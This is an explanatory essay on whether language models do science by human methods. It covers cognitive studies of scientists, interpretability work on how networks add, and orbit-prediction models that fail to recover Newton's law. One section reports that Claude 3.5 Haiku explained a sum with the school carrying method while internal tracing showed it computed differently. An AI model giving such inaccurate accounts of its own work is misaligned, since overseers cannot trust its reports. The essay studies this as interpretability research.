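# Whether large language models learn to do science the way humans do, or by other methods

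## What counts as doing science the way people do

Researchers now use large language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text, for literature reviews, data analysis and, increasingly, producing new results in mathematics and the sciences. A correct result does not show how the model reached it. People typically do science by forming a hypothesis, testing it, and revising it if the test fails. A model that reaches the same finding may have followed a similar process, or it may have used a quite different procedure learned in training. Researchers disagree about which is more likely, partly because they use "method" to mean different things.

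### The models and their training

A neural network consists of layers of simple connected units. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections, called weights, when the output misses its target, and no programmer writes the procedure the network ends up using. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes how developers build such systems in stages. In pretraining, a language model learns to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text, most of it written by people. Further training then makes it useful. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, and behavior that earns reward becomes more likely. Mathematics and programming suit this stage well because a computer can often check the answer.

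Many current models work through a problem in writing before they answer. Most of the literature calls this text a chain of thought, though "written reasoning" is a plainer name. An agent is a language model that repeatedly calls a tool, such as a program that runs code, reads the result, and chooses its next action. The software around it, called the scaffold, prompts the model, passes on its tool calls and keeps its records. A trace is the full record of one run, including the agent's reasoning, actions and observations. Agents matter here because they can run experiments, whereas a model that only answers questions can at most describe them.

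Developers also choose what to reward. Outcome-based training rewards only the final result. Process-based training rewards or corrects the individual steps, and so trains the method itself. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared the two on grade-school arithmetic problems. One version of the model was given five worked examples and then learned only from whether its final answers were right. Another learned to imitate people's step-by-step solutions. The two got nearly the same share of answers wrong, 23.5% and 22.3%. Among solutions with correct final answers, human annotators found at least one faulty step in 19.8% of the outcome-trained model's and 11.4% of the other's. The annotators disagreed often enough to make both figures rough. When the researchers added a second model to pick the best of many attempts,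 the shares with faulty steps fell to 12.4% and 4.4%, and the gap stayed at about 8 percentage points.

In the same experiment, however, Uesato and colleagues trained some of these scoring models only on whether the final answer was correct, and the scores still agreed more closely with human judgments of the individual steps than with the labels used in training. Rewarding results loosens control over the method, but it does not necessarily lead to methods people would reject.

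### Equal answers and different methods

The usual vocabulary for this problem comes from the neuroscientist David Marr, who proposed in 1982 that an information-processing system needs explaining at three levels. The computational level concerns what problem the system solves and what the ideal solution would be. The algorithmic level concerns the representations and procedure the system uses. The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out the procedure. In Marr's example of a cash register, the theory of addition determines what total the register should show, but not how the machine represents numbers or in what order it adds them. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to language models.

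Suppose three people each say that the whole numbers from 1 to 100 add up to 5,050. One added the numbers in turn. Another saw that 1 + 100, 2 + 99 and so on make fifty pairs worth 101 each, and multiplied. The third had read the answer in a book. Asking them for the sum from 1 to 137 would tell them apart. The person who read the answer would be stuck. The one who adds in turn would take longer and might make a mistake, while the one who forms pairs would work out 137 × 138 ÷ 2 = 9,453 about as fast as before. Cognitive psychologists reason the same way when they infer a mental procedure from reaction times and patterns of error.

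The implementation level is hardly in dispute for language models, since chips and weights plainly differ from nerve cells. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) points out that language models reverse the usual situation in brain science, because engineers know the hardware very well but the procedure that billions of automatically tuned weights carry out is obscure. That procedure is the model's learned algorithm, which is distinct from its answers and from its explanation of them.

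A model and a person can match at four levels, and a match at one does not guarantee a match at the next.

*Results* are the easiest to compare. Both parties find the same law or prove the same theorem, or they succeed equally often.

An agent's *observable steps* are which experiments it runs, in what order, and whether it drops a hypothesis after a contrary result.

A model's *written reasoning* can be compared with the transcripts psychologists collect when they ask people to think aloud. It shows more than the steps do, but it may leave out or misdescribe what produced the answer.

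*Internal computation* is the learned algorithm itself. Identifying it requires interpretability research, which works out a network's algorithm from its internal activity. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) argues that without such an interpretation, one can only point to the network's strings of numbers as its representations and to the whole run through its layers as its algorithm. That description fits every network, so it doesn't explain how any particular one works.

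In Marr's terms, results belong to the computational level, and the other three bear on the algorithm. Calling a method "human-like" is therefore vague unless one specifies the level at which it resembles what people do.

### What human scientists do

Psychologists have directly studied how people do science. In an influential account, *Dual Space Search During Scientific Reasoning* (1988), David Klahr and Kevin Dunbar treat discovery as a search through two spaces, one of possible hypotheses and one of possible experiments. What a person finds in either space guides the search in the other.

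In *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, Dunbar and Klahr (1988) studied twenty university students using BigTrak, a toy tank programmed by pressing keys. The students learned every key except RPT, then had 45 minutes to work out, while thinking aloud, what RPT did. The key takes a number, N, and makes the tank repeat the last N instructions once. Seventeen students wrongly assumed at first that N was the number of repetitions, as it was for the keys they already knew. Nineteen eventually found the rule, after an average of about 20 minutes and 18 programs.

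The most informative experiments used programs like "forward 1, fire 1, turn right 15, repeat 2", which helped show what N, the number after "repeat", does. If N counted repetitions, the tank would repeat its last turn twice, or the whole program twice. Instead, it fires and turns once more, because N sets how many of the final steps are repeated. Thirteen students, whom Dunbar and Klahr call Experimenters, varied their programs until they came across a case like this one and inferred the rule from the result. The other seven, the Theorists, had seen the tank repeat sometimes one step and sometimes a whole program. They concluded that N could not be a counter and found the rule by searching their memory for other jobs a number might do. Across the whole group, 28% of experiments had no stated hypothesis.

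The balance shifted considerably in two follow-up studies. In one, ten other adults had to list their ideas before running any experiments, and five named the correct rule without running one. In the other, 22 schoolchildren attempted the original task. Two found the rule, but fourteen said they were certain they had. In 1995 Schunn and Klahr extended the scheme in *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery*, adding searches for ways to represent the data and for new kinds of experimental procedure.

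In the 1990s Dunbar spent a year in four leading molecular biology laboratories in the United States and recorded their weekly meetings. In *How scientists think*, Dunbar counted 99 analogies in sixteen meetings. All but two compared one piece of biology with another. The other two drew on distant fields, as the comparison of an atom to a solar system does, and the scientists used them to explain a point to colleagues, not to form a hypothesis. In four meetings of one laboratory, the scientists discussed 22 results that they had expected, 18 that they had not, and 30 from experiments run without any prediction. The unexpected results took up most of the discussion, with 176 exchanges compared with 23 for the expected ones. Much of the reasoning was also collective. When one researcher drew eleven conclusions from new data, colleagues narrowed, broadened, replaced or rejected seven of them.

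Dunbar also found that the scientists often could not remember the steps in developing a concept, and in interviews after a meeting they rarely recalled the analogies they had just used. People's accounts of their own methods are incomplete, so a gap between what a model writes and what it computes would not by itself distinguish models from scientists.

Human science often departs from the textbook sequence of hypothesis, prediction and test. Dunbar and Klahr cite work showing that even well-trained scientists often draw invalid conclusions from their experiments. In Wason's 2-4-6 task, a test of rule-finding, many people mainly try examples that fit the rule they have in mind. Philosophers dispute whether a single scientific method exists. Karl Popper put the attempt to refute bold conjectures at the centre of science, Thomas Kuhn described long periods of puzzle-solving inside a framework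 that nobody is trying to refute, and Paul Feyerabend denied that any fixed set of rules fits the history of science. People therefore do science in a fairly wide range of ways. An agent that runs an experiment without a hypothesis is doing something that students and molecular biologists routinely do.

### Why a model might learn human methods, and why it might not

One reason to think large language models learn to do science the way people do is that their training data includes textbooks, worked solutions and arguments in which people propose an idea, find a fault in it and try another. Following a proof helps a person predict its next line, and training a network to predict text may push it to follow the proof too. Some problems may also have only a few efficient solutions, in which case very different learners would arrive at similar ones without imitating each other.

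Shared mistakes are better evidence than shared successes that a model reasons the way people do, because any good method gives the right answer. Ku and colleagues describe several such mistakes. GPT-4, a model from 2023, made probability judgments that broke the rules of probability theory in the same systematic pattern as human judgments do. Language models have also tended, as people do, to accept a logical argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. But a model could learn these errors from human text without having the process that causes them in people.

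The opposing case starts from the fact that training rewards accurate prediction but doesn't determine how a model achieves it. A predictor with unlimited computing power could predict human writing superbly by simulating every possible world compatible with the text so far, though nobody thinks that way. What a real network learns therefore also depends on its inductive bias, meaning what a learner tends to assume when the data fit several explanations, and networks and brains may not share the same bias. The text is also an imperfect guide to how scientists work, because papers leave out most of the wrong turns. The sociologist Harry Collins has argued that some scientific skill is tacit and passes between people who work together without being written down. Reinforcement learning on final results then removes even the pressure to resemble the text.

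Prediction can affect a model's behaviour in distinctive ways. Ku and colleagues summarise experiments in which GPT-4 counted the letters in a list correctly 97% of the time when the answer was 30 but only 17% of the time when it was 29, presumably because 30 is more common in writing. Someone counting one letter at a time would have no reason to do so much worse at 29. GPT-4 is long out of date and its scores are not evidence about current systems, but the test still shows how a pattern of errors can reveal a model's method when correct answers would not.

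*How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* (Binz, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) presents arguments from four groups of scientists, two of which take positions near opposite ends of the debate. Emily Bender, Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West hold that language models are "simply models of word form distributions extracted from text" and are no closer to replicating human intelligence than the AI programs that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised decades ago. Eric Schulz and colleagues reply in effect that working with a model is not fundamentally different from working with a research assistant, who also makes mistakes and whose work also needs checking. The two groups are partly addressing different questions. Schulz's group makes a claim about collaboration, which could be true even if models work very differently from people. Bender's group infers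 a limit on what models can do from how they are trained. The scientific and mathematical results of 2026 are strong evidence against that limit, but they don't show whether models use human methods.

*Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) argues more directly for likeness, proposing that people and language models share mechanisms in everyday reasoning. In one analysis, people were less accurate on problems where the model DeepSeek-R1 wrote more text, and the length of that text predicted human accuracy better than another model's answers did. This shows that people and the model have trouble with the same problems. It is harder to tell whether they do so for the same reason, since two different algorithms can both take longer on a hard case.

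A middle view holds that likeness varies with the task and the level of comparison, and the broadest evidence favours it. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) suspected that models work by fundamentally different mechanisms from people, because models can master very hard problems and still fail at simple variants. The team took 28 elements of reasoning from cognitive science, including verification, backtracking and breaking a problem into parts, and looked for them in about 192,000 traces from 18 models and 1,346 transcripts of people thinking aloud. Nearly every element appeared in the models, but models differed from people in when they used them. Models most often began building a solution before setting out the problem. When people went wrong, their reasoning tended to lose coherence and they voiced more awareness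 of their own limits, while the models' mistaken reasoning stayed smooth. The title of a smaller comparison with students' spoken reasoning, *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud: Overly Coherent, Verbose, and Confident* (2026), suggests a similar result.

Li and colleagues then told the models to follow the order of steps found in successful traces. The strongest models gained 9.7 percentage points on loosely defined problems, while weaker models lost accuracy. So at least some of the strong models' departures from that order were habits that instructions could change. All of this evidence comes from written reasoning and doesn't show how the models compute internally.

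Whether reasoning at length makes a model more like people depends on the task. Ku and colleagues found that written reasoning made models almost perfectly rational in choices between gambles, and so less like people. But *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) found that longer reasoning made models' inference strategies more like people's on a task that required gathering information and then drawing a conclusion from it. The best models in that study equalled or beat people at inference but were consistently worse at choosing what to sample, which is part of what Klahr and Dunbar call the search through experiments.

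## How neural networks add numbers: one task, several learned methods

Addition is well suited to studying learned algorithms because the right answers are known, there are several ways to reach them, and a network that only adds can be small enough to analyze in detail. Researchers usually study addition modulo p, or clock arithmetic, in which the numbers run from 0 to p − 1 and then start again. For example, 8 + 5 = 1 on a 12-hour clock.

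Unlike language models, the small networks in these experiments learn from no human text. They receive each number as an arbitrary symbol without digits, so they cannot add column by column and carry. The experiments show which methods networks can learn when nobody demonstrates one.

### The clock method

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to add modulo 113. The training data covered 30% of all possible pairs. The network soon memorised those pairs, answering them perfectly but failing on most others. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Accuracy on the training pairs stayed perfect throughout, so it didn't reveal this change. The network had gradually built a general procedure alongside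 the memorised answers, and its accuracy on unseen pairs jumped as training removed those answers.

The procedure treats numbers as angles. It places each number a on a circle at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p. The whole number k is the frequency, which sets how many times the sequence from 0 to p − 1 winds around the circle. The network stores the position as cos(wa) and sin(wa), and does the same for b. It then adds the two angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as

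cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb).

Finally, it scores each candidate answer c as cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the right answer.

On a 12-hour clock with k = 1, each hour takes up 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 5 is at 150°. The two angles add up to 390°, a full turn plus 30°, which is the position of 1. The candidate 1 scores 1, 2 scores 0.87, and 7, on the opposite side of the clock from 1, scores −1.

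With 113 numbers on a single circle and k = 1, the right answer would score 1 and the candidate next to it 0.998, which leaves almost no margin for error. The network Nanda and colleagues examined used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added up the scores. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the candidate next to it scores about −2.

The evidence for this account is unusually strong. The formula explains 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

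### The pizza method

The clock method has to multiply a value that depends on a by one that depends on b. A transformer can do this through attention, the mechanism that moves information between positions in the input and sets how much each position counts. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59, holding attention constant in one of them. That network also learned to add and arranged the numbers on circles, but the clock formula explained only about 75% of the variation in its scores, while a different formula explained 99%.

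Zhong and colleagues named the second procedure the pizza because it works inside the circle rather than along its edge. It takes the midpoint of the straight line between the two numbers. For 8 and 5, which add up to 1 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint lies in the direction 195° from the centre. For 10 and 3, which have the same sum, it lies in the opposite direction, at 15°. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, and the area around that line forms two opposite slices, so the slice containing the midpoint gives the answer.

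To turn the slice into a number, the network in effect doubles the midpoint's direction. Twice 15° is 30°, and twice 195° is 390°, which is the same position. It doesn't need to multiply a by b for this, since |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t and the ordinary layers of a network compute absolute values easily. The resulting score for a candidate c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c)).

The second factor is the clock's score. The first is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and it depends on how far apart the two numbers are:

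| Candidate c | Clock, either sum | Pizza, 8 + 5 | Pizza, 10 + 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1.00 | 0.71 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −0.71 | −0.26 |

Both methods rank the right answer first, but the pizza method's margin is much smaller for 10 + 3. For 10 + 4 the margin disappears, because the two numbers sit on opposite sides of the circle, so their midpoint is the centre and every candidate answer scores zero.

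This is why the pizza method needs several frequencies. A pair that lies nearly opposite on one circle usually lies closer together on another. The constant-attention network's main circles had frequencies 3, 17 and 44. For two numbers that differ by 10, the first factor is only 0.03 on the circle with k = 3, but 0.93 on the circle with k = 17. Accuracy was 32.8% when Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle, and 91.4% when they kept three. A clock network cut down to three circles still got every answer right.

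The method a network learns depends largely on the strength of its attention. Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with a setting that varied attention from constant (low) to normal (high). Networks with low settings learned the pizza method and those with high settings learned the clock method, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. The boundary was higher in wider networks, so they needed stronger attention to learn the clock method. Their explanation is that extra width makes the ordinary layers more capable but does little for attention. Some networks near the boundary may combine the two methods.

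By Zhong and colleagues' strict measure, only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged their numbers in circles, and the share was between 6% and 12% among networks with two to four layers. They left the rest for later study. Some of those networks arranged numbers along lines or more complicated curves.

### Whether the methods are really different

*The Clock and the Pizza* seemed to show that small changes in a network's design lead to unrelated algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) reply that that paper's two methods are versions of a single, more abstract algorithm.

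Their model is the Chinese Remainder Theorem, an old result about recovering a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7 and remainder 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder means the number could be 3, 10, 17 and so on, and the second means it could be 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 is on both lists, so the number must be 10.

McCracken and colleagues argue that networks do something similar with less precise information. A unit tuned to one frequency becomes active for a group of answers that lie near each other on that frequency's circle, including the right answer and some wrong ones. Units tuned to other frequencies pick out other groups, and the right answer is the one that all the groups share. The number of frequencies needed grows with the logarithm of the modulus, so squaring the modulus only doubles it.

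The prediction held in clock, pizza and simpler networks, for both prime and composite moduli. The researchers also replaced units in the first layer with idealised single-frequency waves, and the networks generally stayed accurate. When the modulus was 66, which has exact divisors, the networks tended to learn frequencies that give exact remainders. The researchers couldn't explain why the simplest one-layer networks learn every available frequency, while networks with another layer or a trainable representation of the numbers learn only a handful.

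*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), a second paper from largely the same team, compares the internal activity of two networks that Zhong and colleagues had published, one clock and one pizza. In the layer where the two should differ, both showed the flat disc that the pizza method predicts. The two designs were also almost indistinguishable across hundreds of newly trained networks. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues conclude that the clock, as Zhong's team described it, is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally.

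The first reply allows that networks may learn two methods at a finer level of description. McCracken and colleagues compare this to a standard search procedure that one programmer builds with a queue and another with a linked list. The second reply disputes even this finer difference. Together, the replies make it hard to cite modular addition as a case where networks learn wholly unrelated methods, but no independent group has settled the matter, and the two papers cover only a narrow class of problems. Later work supports what the two replies agree on. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) describes the circular arrangement as a robust regularity across studies, and *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) explains how particular frequencies emerge from random starting weights.

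If the replies are right, networks of different designs converge on a similar method, as one would expect of a problem with few efficient solutions, but it isn't the method people use. A person asked for 8 + 5 on a clock counts forward, or adds to get 13 and subtracts 12, rather than finding the answer common to groups of candidates on several circles.

### Addition in language models

Language models are a fairer test of whether networks learn human methods, because their training text repeatedly explains how to carry digits. Most research on how they add looks at sums they answer without writing out any steps.

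Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied four openly available models with prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, about 200 units in each of the middle and later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce correct answers. Most of these units responded to a simple pattern. One became active when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and others when a number was even or when the result left a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each unit slightly raised the probability of the answers that fitted its pattern, and the model answered 158 because that number fitted many of the patterns. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics", which they place between a robust algorithm and pure memorisation.

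They tested the idea by switching units off. Removing all the units for one pattern lowered accuracy on problems with that pattern by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and lowered it less on other problems. Removing 25 well-matched units per layer from another model, Pythia, brought its accuracy close to zero at every stage of training they examined. This counts against the possibility that Pythia first learned a proper algorithm and later dropped it. On average, the problems Llama 3 got wrong matched more patterns than those it got right, but the units promoted the correct answer less strongly.

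Nikankin and colleagues note that the models they studied read a number of up to several hundred as a single unit of text. Column addition depends on separating the digits, so these models, like the small networks, faced an obstacle to learning it before training began. A model that reads one digit at a time might add differently.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined two of the same models, GPT-J and Pythia, along with Llama 3.1 8B, and found a much more orderly structure. Each model internally represented the numbers from 0 to 99 as a helix, combining a straight line that tracks size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. The circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the one with period 2 separates odd from even. In GPT-J, attention brings together the helices for the two numbers, the next group of layers builds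 the helix for their sum, and the final layers read off the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this as the clock method.

To test whether the model uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark ran GPT-J on one sum, replaced its activity for one number with activity from a different sum, and measured how far the output moved towards the second sum's answer. The real activity moved it by 8.3 on their scale and an idealised helix moved it by 7.2, so the helix contains most of what the model uses. They suspect the model combines two helices into one using trigonometric identities, but couldn't isolate them. The helix for the sum also mattered less in Llama 3.1, the most accurate of the three models at 98%, and they acknowledge that the clock may be one of several methods in the same model.

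It is odd that one team found a bag of heuristics and another found a clock in the same models. This is probably partly because they looked at different scales. A unit that responds to answers ending in 8 is a heuristic when studied alone, but studying it with its neighbours shows that it is also a point on the period-10 circle. Based on a small exploratory analysis, *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) similarly suggests that some heuristic units are fragments of circuits that work digit by digit. Nikankin and colleagues regard wave-like features as only part of a more complex mechanism.

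Work from 2026 hasn't resolved this. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) notes that heuristics and exact calculation may coexist in one model, and that its own methods can't single out one algorithm. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) describes a unified account of how language models do arithmetic as still an open problem. The heuristic and exact-calculation accounts both involve many partial clues about size and remainder acting in parallel. They disagree on whether the clues form an organised calculation. The place to look for the answer is the combining step, which Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate.

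### How Claude adds 36 and 59

The best-known example is in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), which describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model the company released in 2024, adds 36 and 59 without writing out any steps. One path estimates the sum while another, running in parallel, works out the last digit exactly. If the estimate is in the low or middle nineties and the last digit is 5, the answer has to be 95.

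The last-digit path resembles a lookup table. It uses features, which are patterns of internal activity that researchers can link to recognisable concepts. A review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* describes one feature that becomes active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that makes answers ending in 5 more likely.

When asked how it got the answer, Claude describes the school method of adding six and nine to get fifteen, writing 5 and carrying the 1, then adding three, five and one to get nine. That method works from right to left, and the tens digit depends on the carry. In the traced computation, Claude estimates the size of the sum and works out its last digit in parallel, and Anthropic found no sign of the school method.

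Anthropic suggests that Claude learns to explain arithmetic and to do it in different ways. It learns to explain by imitating explanations that people wrote, but it has to learn to produce the answer directly, without hints from its training text about how to do that internally. If so, Claude's description was never based on its computation, and the mismatch between them isn't concealment.

People misreport their methods too. The molecular biologists, for example, couldn't recall the analogies they had just used. But Claude's account is harder to detect as wrong than a lapse of memory, because it fluently describes the textbook procedure, which leads to the right answer. Only the internal tracing showed that Claude had used a different method. A model's description of its work in the terms a human scientist would use is therefore little evidence that it worked that way.

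The two paths are probably real, but Claude may also use others that the tracing missed. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) study an approximate copy of the model made of easier-to-read parts, then test their findings by changing activity in the original. The method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their published examples are successes that capture a small fraction of what the model does.

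In the example, the model also answered at once and explained its answer afterwards. Steps written before the answer can play a different role, because the model reads its own text as it continues. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, looked for the carry in both places. Dalton gave sums of two-, four- and six-digit numbers to Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from successive stages of training.

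Dalton could tell from the model's internal activity whether a column received a carry, but attempts to change the carry rarely had the expected effect. If the model used the carry as people do, switching it from 0 to 1 in a suitable sum should raise one digit by one and leave the rest alone. One technique for making the switch produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 test cases in the final model and 1.6% in the earliest version, and another technique never produced it. Either the model doesn't rely on carries in the textbook way, or the interventions missed the place where it does. Dalton can't tell which, and knows of no study that has established a conventional algorithm inside a model trained to reason in writing.

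The written carries affected the model's later predictions. When Dalton blocked access to the lines where the model had applied a carry, those predictions changed more in the two later versions than in the earliest. All three versions also answered more accurately when given reasoning written by the final version, which had gone through reinforcement learning, than when given reasoning written by the earlier two. So a model may add by overlapping clues when it answers immediately and still use something like the school method when it writes the sum out. These results on addition don't establish whether written reasoning is reliable in general.

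### From arithmetic to scientific reasoning

Arithmetic shows that a system trained on human text can give the right answer and explain it as a person would, while computing it in another way. If that happens with 36 + 59, where the human method is short and appears in many textbooks, it could easily happen with a scientific inference.

The particular method is much less likely to carry over to science. There are only 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, and a model can learn patterns that cover nearly all of them. A scientific investigation has many steps that depend on each other, and a model does most of them in writing or through tools. Its internal shortcuts may influence which experiment it chooses, but the result comes from outside the model and can still contradict the hypothesis. A chemist's pocket calculator also does arithmetic differently from a person, but nobody concludes that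 the chemist's experiments follow an alien method. Human researchers routinely use rules of thumb, too, when they decide what to try next.

The tools that exposed these methods are not yet practical for most scientific work. In 2025, Anthropic needed a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits for a prompt of a few dozen words, and a model's written reasoning on a hard problem can run to thousands of words. Researchers therefore usually have to infer a model's method from the steps it takes and the mistakes it makes.

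The dispute over clocks and pizzas is also relevant to making that inference. Two networks can use the same algorithm when described broadly but different ones when described in more detail, and the same is true of a model and a scientist. A program that generates ten thousand formulas at random and keeps the one that best fits the data is, in the loosest sense, proposing and testing hypotheses. To tell whether it works as people do, one has to examine details such as where its candidate formulas come from and what it does when one fails.

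## What models trained on physics data learn, and whether two of them agree

Physics allows a similar test with something closer to a scientific theory. Researchers can generate data from a law they know, train a network on the data alone, and look for the law in what the network has learned. Planetary motion suits this test well because people have explained it in two different ways. In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler found that each planet moves along an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict its position. Isaac Newton later showed that the ellipses result from gravity, the same force that makes apples fall.

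### Testing what a model assumes

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on ten million simulated solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets. The model received only positions, recorded every week or every six months, and learned to predict the next ones. Its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position in solar systems outside its training data.

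A model could predict this well using Newton's law or some other regularity. To find out which, Vafa and colleagues devised an "inductive bias probe". It gives the model a few examples of a new task. Many rules would fit those examples, so the model's guesses about the remaining cases show which rules it tends to use.

The simplest version of the probe involves something that moves along a line, which MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?* compares to a frog jumping between lily pads in a row. The frog calls out "right", "left" or "stay", and a model learns to predict the next call. If the frog starts on the first pad, "right, right, left" and "stay, right" both leave it on the second. The probe then has five steps:

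1. Choose a candidate "world model", meaning a claim about which facts determine what can happen next. Here the only such fact is the frog's current pad, which is called the state.
2. Create many small datasets that respect the claim. Each one gives every pad a random label, 0 or 1, and lists 100 sequences of calls with the label of the pad where each ends.
3. Train a separate copy of the model on each dataset. This further training is called fine-tuning.
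4. Have every copy label sequences that were not in its dataset.
5. Check whether the copies give the same label to sequences that end on the same pad, and whether they tell different pads apart.

With five pads, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same pad consistently and 0.68 for telling pads apart, where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. Yet it always predicted a possible next call. Results from the board game Othello suggest how both can be true. Models that almost always predicted legal moves tended to confuse different boards if the same next moves were legal on both. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned one model to reconstruct the board, it often got pieces wrong but still got the set of legal moves right, so it had kept roughly as much information about the board as its original task required.

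An orbit's state consists of the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned 100 copies of the model on quantities calculated from the state and compared them with a method that was given the state directly. The copies often predicted similar values for two orbits in very different states, and different values for two orbits in similar states.

### The force laws

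The best-known part of the study concerns the force itself. Newton's law says that the gravitational force between a planet and its star is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned the orbit model on the true forces at 1% of the points along the orbits of our own solar system. Its predictions for the other points were poor.

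The researchers then fine-tuned the model to predict the size of the force in thousands of simulated systems. A light planet and a heavy one follow nearly the same orbit, so the planet's mass can't be inferred from its path. The training data therefore included two force values from each test system, which left only the distance to vary. They then ran symbolic regression, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers, on five random samples of the model's predictions.

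| Sample | Formula that best fitted the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

None of these resembles Newton's law, and three don't contain the distance. The same search found Newton's law in all five samples when it was used with a simple method that was given the true state and copied from the most similar known cases, so the task was feasible.

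Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample, which is somewhat stronger than the evidence supports. The five samples, which they call galaxies, all came from the predictions of one fine-tuned model. The safer conclusion is that no short formula describes those predictions, so the search for one returns a different poor fit each time.

The model "predicts like Kepler, not Newton" in the sense that it continues an orbit accurately. What it has learned doesn't help with a closely related quantity that follows directly from Newton's theory. The comparison is slightly inexact, because Kepler's laws are compact and apply to every planet. Vafa and colleagues describe their model as relying on task-specific heuristics, which they compare to the bag of heuristics that Nikankin's team found in language models doing arithmetic.

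### General-purpose language models on the same task

The orbit model has 109 million parameters (adjustable weights) and was not trained on any text. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Harvard and MIT Study*, a newsletter article about the work, objects to calling it a foundation model, a term usually reserved for large models trained on broad data. The article puts the largest language models at one to two trillion parameters, about ten thousand times as many. A failure in the small model is therefore weak evidence about what a large one can do.

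Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, they gave the model 450 positions of a planet and the size of the force at ten of them, and asked for the force at the other 440. The prompt explained that the planet was orbiting the sun but called the forces only "outcomes". A physicist who suspected gravity could have checked by multiplying each outcome by the square of the planet's distance from the sun, since for gravity the result is the same throughout an orbit.

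Most of the answers were poor. Vafa and colleagues fitted formulas to them and got F ∝ m₁ for both o3 and Gemini and F ∝ 1/(m₂ − 0.50) for Claude. Neither formula includes distance. The prompt gave the models the trajectories, so The Algorithmic Bridge is wrong to report that they predicted the trajectories accurately before making up force laws.

This is fairly weak evidence about language models. The true force differed much more between the five systems than along most of the orbits, so a formula fitted to all five together could do quite well from the masses alone. The models also had to write out hundreds of numbers. All three could have stated Newton's law if asked, but they mostly failed to recognise it in an unlabelled column of numbers. That is a real shortcoming in a scientist, but it is different from not knowing the theory.

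*NewtonBench* (2025) is a more direct test, with 324 tasks in 12 areas of physics. It alters familiar laws so that models can't simply recall them. Eleven language models showed a "clear but fragile" ability to find the altered laws by running experiments in simulated systems. Frontier models have since produced research-level results in theoretical physics, so the orbit studies are best read as evidence about what a network learns from prediction alone.

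### From Kepler to Newton

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces much of the orbit model's failure to how it received positions. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given every bin its own symbol. The model was not told which symbols stood for neighbouring places, and it learned only a rough map in training. The best linear readout of position from its internal codes for the symbols explained 86% of the variation, and a circular orbit came out as a fuzzy cloud of points. These errors make it hard to work out the distance to the sun, which Newton's law of gravity depends on.

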